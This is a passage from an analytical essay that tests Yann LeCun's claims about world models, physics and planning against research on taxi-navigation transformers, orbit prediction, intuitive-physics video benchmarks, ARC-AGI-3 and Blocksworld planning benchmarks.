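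The researchers tested the effect of detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a different legal one, with a set probability at each move. With no detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route network's journeys were valid. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, 69 per cent were valid, and with a 10 per cent chance, 8 per cent were. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and a 1 per cent chance at each of 40 moves puts at least one detour into about a third of journeys. About the same share failed, so it seems that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make the route fail.

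This strongly supports LeCun's argument, because a detour is an action the network didn't choose, and he says language models lack the ability to predict what follows from such actions.

The random-walk network did much better, with 97 per cent of its routes still valid when half the moves were random detours. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that network's activations and reached a different conclusion about its map. They could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also ran an editing test like those in the Othello work. With the taxi one move from its destination, they changed the activations to represent it at a different neighbouring intersection, where the correct move was different. The network then chose the correct move for the false position in 93 per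 cent of 200 test scenes, and never did so without the edit.

They argue that the network has a good map but fails because it loses track of its position. The network represents each intersection as a direction in the space of its activations, and this space is too small to keep more than 4,500 directions separate. The directions overlap, so activating one partly activates others. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the network may then pick a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions.

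When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position after every move, success on a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed. An accurate map gives LeCun's critics weaker support if the network can't use it reliably.

Beckmann and colleagues also confirmed that the networks trained on shortest routes had poor maps. Their measurements compare networks trained on different kinds of route:

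| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Streets recovered by a probe | Success on the severe detour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with random variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The networks in the last two rows have the same number of layers and the same width, so size doesn't explain the difference. The random-walk network had about three times as much data, but the content of the data probably matters more. A shortest route contains only good moves, so a network trained only on shortest routes has no examples of what follows a bad one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random legal games handled forced moves almost perfectly and one trained on championship games failed at once.

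This partly supports LeCun, since it suggests that predicting sequences of expert behaviour is a poor way to learn the consequences of actions. But it also suggests that the same architecture, trained by the same next-token method, can learn them if the data include enough exploration. Human writing falls somewhere between expert behaviour and exploration. It records many mistakes and their results, but people mostly write down what they found worth reporting.

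Beckmann and colleagues also compared two smaller random-walk networks, one trained only to predict the next token and the other trained to predict its own next internal state as well. The extra objective raised the share of streets that a probe could recover from 82 to 95 per cent. This is slight evidence for LeCun's long-held view that networks should predict abstract representations. But both networks succeeded about 78 per cent of the time in the detour test.

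### Orbits and the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them. The test draws on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, and Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of force that also applies to cannonballs and comets.

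They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It did this almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force for 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need very little help, since force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

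With a larger set of training examples, the researchers used software to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. For four other samples, it returned four other formulas, all nonsense. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

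Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different parts of its data. They found something similar in Othello, where a network trained to write out the whole board often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves. Next-token training had rewarded it only for tracking as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attributed part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token with no built-in relation to its neighbours. The network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it did so only roughly. This left it with a distorted map of space, so it couldn't compute the distance to the sun accurately.

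Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own errors. This gave better predictions than tokens did. But with 100 past positions available, the network's activations still encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the Newtonian force only moderately well. When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, the force could be read from the activations with an R² of about 0.999.

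The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions, so training would not have pushed it towards forces. The success with two positions is less impressive than it looks, because a network given only the last two positions can't predict the next accurately without working out the acceleration, which here is the force up to a constant factor. Probes also show only that the force is present, not that the network would apply it to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

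The difference between Kepler's method and Newton's is close to the one LeCun cares about. A force law can be used to predict where a planet would go if something pushed it, but an ellipse fitted to the planet's past orbit cannot. When a network is trained on undisturbed orbits, both methods score equally well, or the ellipse does slightly better, and nothing in the training data indicates that the network will be tested on pushes.

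### Evidence from large language models

The networks in these experiments are small and trained on narrow tasks. This makes them easy to study, but it is unclear how far the results apply to models trained on a large part of the internet.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names to general-purpose models from the Llama 2 family and recorded the activations. A probe that computed only weighted sums of those activations could estimate the latitude and longitude of places left out of its training. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Nobody had trained the models to make maps or timelines, so these representations of places and dates seem to have formed because they help to predict text.

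A language model whose activations place Lyon south-east of Paris represents settled facts, much as an atlas does. LeCun never denied that language models store a great deal of knowledge, but this kind of knowledge doesn't include predictions of what happens when somebody acts.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper included a test closer to LeCun's question. They gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and checked whether it judged the same further statements to be consistent with both. It scored 0.21 out of 1, which suggests that it solved the puzzles without keeping consistent track of which arrangements were still possible. All the models in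 this test were old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

The 2025 paper tested newer models on gravity. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, along with the force at about 10 of them, and asked them to predict the force at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the unknown numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Models like these can recite Newton's law, so they had the knowledge but failed to recognise that it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and a person given a column of unexplained numbers might not have spotted the law either.

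*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) examines how a large model uses concepts that it could put into words. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens estimates how strongly each pattern of activations inside the model pushes it towards saying particular words later on, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The patterns the lens picks out are concepts that the model is ready to name, even if it never names them.

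The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate it in a band of intermediate layers. When the pattern for France is active there, Claude can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. Separate rules of thumb wouldn't allow one representation to be used in so many ways. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more demanding abilities, such as multi-step reasoning.

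This applies the approach of the Othello editing experiment to a model of commercial scale, and it is good evidence that large models use some of their internal representations flexibly. The experiment doesn't test whether those representations predict the effects of actions. The lens also finds only what the model could express in words, so it might miss a representation of, say, the layout of a room. Anthropic has an interest in its model looking sophisticated, but blocking part of a network and observing what fails is unlikely to produce this result by chance.

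The J-space and the seating puzzles both fit the view that a large model builds partial representations, uses some of them well and doesn't always keep them consistent with one another.

### Working out the rules of a new environment

The easiest way to test LeCun's question about new actions is to put a system in an unfamiliar environment and watch what it does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does roughly this by placing a system in small interactive environments without explaining the rules. The system has to work out what its actions do by trying them and observing the results, then reach a goal. People can solve all of the environments.

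At the release, the best language model scored 0.5 per cent, a result that fitted LeCun's view very well. The foundation's own verified scores then rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Test harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | at the benchmark's release | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | verified by ARC Prize | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
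| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the state of the environment to the model, carries out the action the model selects, and determines how much of the earlier history stays in the model's input. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for comparisons because that harness works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's features for managing long histories, in this case OpenAI's. ARC Prize reported both figures on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so the 37-point gap comes from the software, not from an improvement in the model.

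OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web, by contrast, ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing one company's network with another's. The 99.9 per cent score is relevant to what people can build around a language model, because anyone who deploys an agent will use whatever software makes it work best. The gap also suggests that, under the Standard harness, Astra had trouble retaining what it had found out as well as finding it out. This is more relevant to LeCun's complaint about memory than to his complaint about world models.

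Scores rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent within six months, under a harness that treats all companies alike. This is evidence against the claim that language models can't learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions. LeCun can still reasonably reply that the environments are small and tidy, and that a system can explore them without risk. A physical robot faces continuous motion, friction and objects that break, and the scores don't show whether text can teach a system anything about those.

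A high score also doesn't show how the system got it. The system might predict the effect of each action before taking it, as LeCun wants, or it might try things, note what happened and avoid repeating mistakes. The taxi research shows that behaviour alone can mislead in both directions. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in a network whose behaviour had suggested there wasn't one, while the shortest-route network gave nearly perfect directions with hardly any map.

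### How much a shallow model allows

LeCun regards any world models that language models form as shallow, and much of this evidence supports him. A network learns what helps it predict its training data, which may be a rule of thumb that fails when conditions change. The shortest-route network and the orbit network both seemed to have mastered their tasks until they were tested on slightly different ones. This brittleness would matter to anyone trying to use an agent against defenders who react, because their reactions change the conditions the agent faces.

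It is less clear whether shallowness also makes a system incapable. The shortest-route network found 97 per cent of the best routes with almost no internal map. A good collection of rules of thumb may be enough for tasks that closely resemble the training data, and much valuable work, including a lot of programming, resembles work that people have written down before.

Agents can also avoid some prediction by observing results directly. An agent that edits a program doesn't need an accurate forecast of what the change will do if it can run the program and read the error message. The network in the taxi experiments received no signal that a turn was illegal, and it had to infer its position from its own list of moves. A navigation system that could check a street sign at each corner would handle most of those detours even with a poor map. Feedback may be one reason why models with doubtful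 world models have done so well on long software tasks, though nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from it.

LeCun is right that a system needs to predict the result of an irreversible action before taking it, because feedback would come too late. But this is a poor reason to feel reassured, since being unable to foresee damage doesn't make an agent less able to cause it.

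## Can text teach how the physical world behaves?

LeCun thinks text holds too little data about the physical world to give a network common sense. He supports this with a calculation comparing a language model's training text with what a young child sees.

### Counting bytes

In LeCun's slides for his 2024 Harvard lecture, a language model trains on 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each:

10^13 × 2 = 2 × 10^13 bytes

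A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. About 2 million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes to the brain, and LeCun credits each with about 10 bytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 bytes

By this count, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the language model, and passed the model's total after 300 hours awake. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text.

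The figure of 10 bytes per second per fibre seems the least certain. At 1 byte per second, vision would bring in 2 megabytes a second, or about 10^14 bytes in total, and the child would have received only about six times as much data as the language model.

A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. By LeCun's figures, an hour of looking at a blank wall supplies 72 gigabytes. Most of what the eye receives changes little from one moment to the next, whereas people write to tell others things they don't already know.

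How far video can be compressed depends on what needs to be kept. In *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a network reduces the changes in a four-second clip to 256 symbols from a vocabulary of 25,000, which takes less than 470 bytes. At that rate, a child's 16,000 hours come to about 7 gigabytes, or one three-thousandth of LeCun's figure for text. This is certainly too low, because the system also needs the clip's first frame and a large video generator to fill in the detail. But the child's total can be anything from 50 times the text to a tiny fraction of it, so the ratio gives his argument little support.

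LeCun could reply that repetition is useful, because a network learns from video by exploiting the regularities in it. That is fair, but then his argument depends on the kind of data a learner gets, and the number of bytes no longer matters. People born blind receive none of the data in his calculation but still learn how objects behave through touch, sound and their own movements. This counts against his calculation, though it fits his broader view that people learn about the world mainly by sensing it.

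### Unwritten knowledge and unpredictable pictures

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) describes common sense as a collection of world models that an animal uses to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. Babies learn in their first months, mostly by watching, that objects don't vanish or jump from place to place. Adults take this knowledge for granted, so they have little reason to write it down.

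Still, a lot of physics is written down in textbooks, repair manuals and accident reports. *PhysMent* (2026) gives language models physics problems and lets them run experiments in a simulator before they answer. DeepSeek R1, which works only with text, averaged 48.5 per cent, close to GPT-5.5's 50 per cent, and it relied more on prior knowledge than on the simulator. It had evidently learned a fair amount of physics from text, at least the kind that can be posed as word problems.

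LeCun's other reason is the technical one he gave Manyika, that a network can give a probability to every possible next word but not to every possible next frame of a video. Even for small colour pictures, 224 pixels square with 256 levels for each of three colours, there are 256^150,528 possibilities. That number has more than 360,000 digits, so no network can list every picture.

A network can instead output a single predicted picture, but this works poorly when the future is uncertain. If a ball might roll left or right, the picture with the smallest average error shows a faint ball in both places. The network also uses capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the missing or future input and can leave out such details.

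In his slides, LeCun wrote that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". PhiZero avoids this limit by making video discrete. Its developers first trained a network to turn changes in a scene into symbols. They then trained a model that had already learned from images and text to predict those symbols one at a time, as a language model predicts words. A video generator turns the predicted symbols into video.

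On a benchmark that compares generated videos with footage of what really happened, PhiZero scored 41.2, against 21.2 for the video generator it was built on. Giving that generator a better text prompt raised its score only to 26.6. PhiZero's lead over the best rival, which scored 39.5, is small, and its developers ran these comparisons themselves.

This result supports LeCun's views that a system should predict an abstract summary of a scene before its pixels and that words are too coarse for this task. But it shows that token-by-token prediction can handle video once another network has supplied suitable tokens. His objection therefore applies to raw pixels, and developers can keep the method behind language models while changing what the tokens represent.

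### Spotting the impossible

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring how long they look. Computer scientists test networks in a similar way. They show a network two nearly identical videos, one of which breaks a law of physics, and check whether its predictions are less accurate for the impossible one. Guessing would identify the impossible video 50 per cent of the time.

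Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, ran this test on V-JEPA, a video version of LeCun's architecture, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). V-JEPA predicts a representation of the next few frames, and the researchers measured its surprise as the gap between this prediction and the real frames. On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 per cent of the time, and it matched or beat people on every property in the benchmark's private test set. On two other benchmarks it scored 66 and 62 per cent.

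Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two multimodal language models that accept video as well as text, did little better than untrained networks, as did VideoMAEv2, a video network that predicts pixels. The comparison isn't quite even, since the language models had to identify the impossible video in words, while the researchers measured V-JEPA's surprise directly from its predictions. Garrido and colleagues also cautioned that the results don't rule out language models acquiring intuitive physics.

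Four months later, several of the same researchers published a harder test. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA's advantage nearly disappeared:

| Model | Main training | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Video, predicting representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video, predicting representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
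| VideoMAEv2 | Video, predicting pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text, with images and video | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text, with images and video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

These are each model's best results from about a dozen settings, so they slightly overstate how well the models do. On a separate set of videos whose answers the researchers kept private, the best video model, V-JEPA 2, scored 56.4 per cent and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56.1, both close to guessing. People scored 92.4.

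More video didn't help much. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA 2 network trained on 1.73 million hours, more than 3,600 times as much, scored 52 per cent in the same comparison.

The children's footage amounts to about 3 per cent of the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, so the first result isn't a direct test of LeCun's calculation. But the V-JEPA 2 network trained on more than 100 times those 16,000 hours and still barely did better than guessing. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by connecting what they see with how they move, which a camera doesn't record. This suggestion fits LeCun's definition of a world model, which includes actions, better than it fits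 his comparison of data volumes.

A network might also hold knowledge that its surprise doesn't reveal. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues trained probes, like those in the Othello experiments, to detect impossible events from the activations of several video networks (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, did best, with 73.9 per cent against 66.0 for V-JEPA 2. A scene counted as correct only if both possible videos ranked above both impossible ones, so guessing would give about 17 per cent. These scores therefore aren't comparable with those in the table. On a second benchmark, V-JEPA did best, with 95.0 per cent against VideoMAE's 91.9. The choice between predicting pixels and predicting representations is central to LeCun's case, but neither approach did better on both benchmarks.

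High scores can mislead too. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, showed V-JEPA 2 the first second and a half of simulated videos and used trained classifiers to predict whether two objects would touch. The predictions were right 73.2 per cent of the time, against 74.2 per cent for people. But the model disagreed with the majority of people on 26.4 per cent of the videos, while two random halves of the human group disagreed with each other on only 4.8 per cent. The model did better than people on linked objects and much worse on falling dominoes (58 per cent, against 69 for people). The researchers suspect that it relies more on patterns visible in the scene than on simulating what will happen next, which is the ability LeCun wants a world model to provide.

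*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) tested whether the surprise measured in V-JEPA networks comes from the right part of the picture. For a small network, the score for the whole picture and the score for the place where the impossible event happened disagreed on 28.7 per cent of pairs early in training and about 11 per cent by the end. Some early successes came from surprise at an irrelevant part of the scene.

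So LeCun was right that the language models of 2025 had a poor grasp of physical events in video. But training on video instead of text didn't solve the problem, and the architecture he favoured had most of the same difficulties.

### Newer models

The multimodal models of 2026 train on large amounts of images and video as well as text, so LeCun's comparison with text alone no longer describes them. They still do badly on many physics tests. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on pairs of simulated videos in which the objects start in the same places but differ in a hidden property such as friction, so only one of the two ends in a collision. A model gets credit only if it is right about both. GPT-5.5 scored 22.4 per cent, slightly below random guessing. Even a system built specially for such problems scored only 27.1 per cent.

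*TriPhysBench* (2026) tests models with physics questions about videos. The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 0.50 out of 1 for correctness. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen did better than smaller ones, which is mild evidence that scaling helps here.

The evidence on whether these models can tell realistic videos from unrealistic ones is mixed. In one example from *PhyGround* (2026), a frisbee's shadow doesn't follow the frisbee's path. People rated the shadow's realism 1 out of 5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 5. *Physis-Lang* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's ratings agreed with people's in most cases, though the comparison was meant to justify the paper's use of GPT-5.5 as a judge. Good scores may also overstate what a model can do. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that on an earlier benchmark a model could answer some questions from their wording, without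 using the video.

Models improve a lot when they can experiment. In PhysMent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5 to 66.7 per cent as the researchers allowed it more simulator rounds, up to 20. GPT-5.5 peaked at 51.4 per cent with a limit of five rounds, so more rounds don't always help. A simulator gives a model some of what LeCun says it lacks, a way to find out what an action would do before taking it. This approach works only where someone has already written a simulator.

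### Robots with language models inside

Language models can also control robots. To build RT-2, published in 2023, Google DeepMind's engineers started with a model trained on images and text from the web. They divided each part of a robot arm's movement into 256 steps and wrote every movement as a short string of numbers, so the model could produce movements as tokens. They then trained the model on a mix of recorded robot demonstrations and web data. RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 32 per cent for DeepMind's previous controller.

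The web data taught RT-2 to recognise objects it had never handled and to work out which one a person meant. It didn't teach the robot any new movements, as the developers acknowledged. The robot's physical skills all came from the demonstrations. This is close to what LeCun would predict about text. Some later controllers, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, use a language model to understand the scene and the instruction, and a separate network to produce smooth, continuous movements. Their designers have in effect accepted part of his point about continuous signals while keeping language models.

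LeCun prefers to measure progress by everyday skills. He notes in both the 2022 paper and the 2024 slides that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and adds in the slides that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go and that any house cat can plan complex actions. Waymo has narrowed the driving gap somewhat, with driverless taxis that carry paying passengers in several American cities. But the taxis keep to areas the company has prepared for and needed millions of miles of driving first, and no machine has come close to the teenager's speed of learning. LeCun attributes that speed to the teenager's 17 years of seeing and moving before learning to drive.

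Household robots are further behind. Companies have shown robots folding laundry, but these demonstrations are weak evidence of how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. We can't infer much about software from this, because a software environment already consists of discrete symbols and an agent can read the results of its actions as text. LeCun's reasons for expecting a language model to fail in a kitchen don't apply to software.

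## Can language models plan?

In the lecture that Brown University reported, LeCun tied planning to having a world model. To plan in this sense, a system searches over imagined sequences of actions until it finds one whose predicted result is good enough. An agent working on software can act first and read the result afterwards, but LeCun doesn't count that as planning.

With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100 sequences of two actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. Good search methods avoid checking most of them, but still tend to take longer on harder problems.

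A language model, by contrast, does a fixed amount of computation for each token, because it runs its input through the same layers once. When asked for a one-word answer, it does as much computation on an unsolved conjecture as on a school arithmetic problem of the same length. A model that has to answer immediately therefore can't search longer when the problem is harder, which is probably the best reason to doubt that language models plan.

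### Stacking blocks

Computer scientists at Arizona State University, including Subbarao Kambhampati, built *PlanBench*, the best-known test of whether language models can plan (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). In its main puzzle, Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of coloured blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The model reads these rules in English, along with one solved example, and writes a plan for a new arrangement. Software checks the plan step by step and accepts any plan that works.

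In one problem, the yellow block is on the orange one, the red block is on the blue one, and the goal is to have orange on top of red. The shortest plan takes four actions: lift yellow, put it on the table, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan took six because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, but the plan worked and counted as a success.

The 600 problems use at most five blocks. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8 per cent of them, and GPT-4, added in a later version, solved 34.3 per cent. GPT-4 solved about as many, 33 per cent, when the plan also had to be optimal. An early report on the benchmark, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), gave a preliminary human baseline of 70 per cent for that harder task, so people sometimes fail at it too.

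PlanBench also has a task very close to LeCun's definition of a world model. The model is given an arrangement of blocks and a list of legal actions, and has to describe the resulting arrangement. GPT-4 got this right 31.8 per cent of the time and InstructGPT-3 0.6 per cent, so GPT-4 usually failed to predict the effects of actions even when it didn't have to choose them.

To test how much the models relied on familiar words, the researchers disguised the puzzle by replacing the names of its blocks, actions and relations with misleading words or random strings. Conventional planning software treats the disguised version as the same problem, but language models mostly failed at it. In Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's (2024) *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems, but all the ordinary models solved less than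 5 per cent of the disguised ones. Giving GPT-4 the key for translating the names back raised its score only to 10 per cent. The researchers concluded that such models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", which is close to LeCun's view.

### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers make a reasoning model by further training a language model with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check and writes out intermediate steps before each answer. The training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to produce the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

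The network still does a fixed amount of computation per token, but it can now write more tokens before it answers, so a hard problem can get thousands of times as much computation as an easy one. The text also serves as working memory. A model can write down where the blocks are after each move and use that record when it generates later tokens.

On the ordinary Blocksworld problems, o1-preview scored 97.8 per cent. It solved 52.8 per cent of the disguised problems, and 37.3 per cent when the researchers used a new disguise made of random strings, in case the old one had appeared in its training data. On 110 undisguised problems that needed plans of at least 20 steps, it scored only 23.6 per cent. The researchers also altered 100 problems so that no plan could solve them. The model correctly identified 27 of these as impossible and gave a full plan for 54.

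It also cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with less than $2 for any of the ordinary models. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

Models have improved greatly since then. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and the routing of delivery trucks. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems each system solved. The last row is the best conventional planner in the comparison, whose results can't be affected by a change of names.

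| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are reasoning models, and the two earlier GPT models are not. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Under LeCun's formula, a model that made unfixable errors at a rate of 1 per cent per step would have about one chance in 35 million of producing a valid plan of that length.

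Gemini narrowly beat the conventional planners, but the comparison favored Gemini because the planners had only 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. They would probably have solved more with computing power close to Gemini's. Gemini's results were also uneven. It solved all 45 problems in one domain with repetitive action patterns, but only 16 of 45 in a domain called Rovers, where the best planner solved 34.

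Disguising the names still lowered the models' scores, though much less than before. Gemini sometimes worked out from a disguised problem's structure that it was Sokoban or Blocksworld, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But in the four of the eight domains that it never recognised, disguising the names made it solve only seven fewer problems in total. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was only retrieving remembered plans.

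In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested recent models on PlanBench's disguised Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 97 per cent without tools, while GPT-5.4 scored 33 per cent. The gap may come partly from the models' settings, such as how much reasoning each did before answering. The researchers also used a third language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference plan, which is less dependable than using a checking program.

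*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a paper on training models to recover from wrong moves, still repeats the claim that ordinary models reliably fail on Blocksworld problems with more than a few blocks, citing work from 2023 and 2024. The claim is still fair for models that answer immediately. GPT-4.1 solved only 3 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34.

Models do worse when they have to read the problem from a picture. *Plan-Bench* (2026), a different benchmark despite its name, tests 28 models that accept images on spatial understanding, the order of events and planning in several steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0 per cent on the planning questions and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten the conventional planners on written problems, scored 43.9. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on spatial understanding than on planning,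 at 56.4 and 42.5, so they seem to have more trouble working out what is in the scene than deciding what to do about it.

### Is a chain of reasoning a search?

A written chain of reasoning can include everything LeCun's definition of planning requires. The model proposes a move, writes down the arrangement that would result, and tries another move if the first would block the goal. These written arrangements are predictions, because nothing has moved yet.

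But a reasoning model doesn't search systematically. A planner that checks every possibility can prove that a small problem has no solution, whereas o1-preview usually responded to unsolvable problems with an impossible plan. The models also often don't need to search much. When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld, they found that it often put every block on the table and then built the goal. This recipe always works and requires comparing hardly any alternatives. People also solve familiar problems by recipe, so this doesn't make Gemini's plans worse, but its success is weaker evidence of the general ability that LeCun describes.

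LeCun's remark that systems which choose among many candidates are no longer pure LLMs fits reasoning models poorly. OpenAI hasn't published how o1 works, but DeepSeek-R1 is open, and it writes a single chain, one token at a time. Its developers changed how the model was trained, not how it generates text. Reasoning models haven't changed LeCun's opinion of agents, which he criticised at Brown a year and a half after o1 came out.

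LeCun's stronger objection is that text is a poor medium for planning in the physical world. A sentence can record where five blocks are, but no practical amount of text could record the position and motion of everything on a cluttered table. His own design would therefore search over predicted states in an abstract representation. The success of written reasoning in Blocksworld is weak evidence that language models can plan for robots, but good evidence that they can plan in programming, mathematical proofs and computer networks, where people already describe states in symbols.

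Language models can also hand the search to other software. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, a model translates an English description into PDDL, a formal language that states what each action requires and what it changes. A conventional planner then searches for a plan, and the model corrects the PDDL if something fails. With this system, GPT-5.4's score rose from 33 to 100 per cent on disguised Blocksworld and from 21 to 90 per cent on warehouse and transport problems. The system fully meets LeCun's definition, because the planner predicts the state after every action it considers. The language model supplies the world model by writing down the rules. The approach works only where someone can state the rules exactly. It barely improved the scores of Gemini 3 Flash, which were already close to perfect.

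### Choosing the rhyme first

Planning might also happen inside the network, without any written steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

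The researchers had expected Claude to improvise until the last word of the line and then pick one that rhymed. To check, they built a substitute network that imitates Claude's calculations with 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, since "like" can introduce a comparison that ends in "rabbit".

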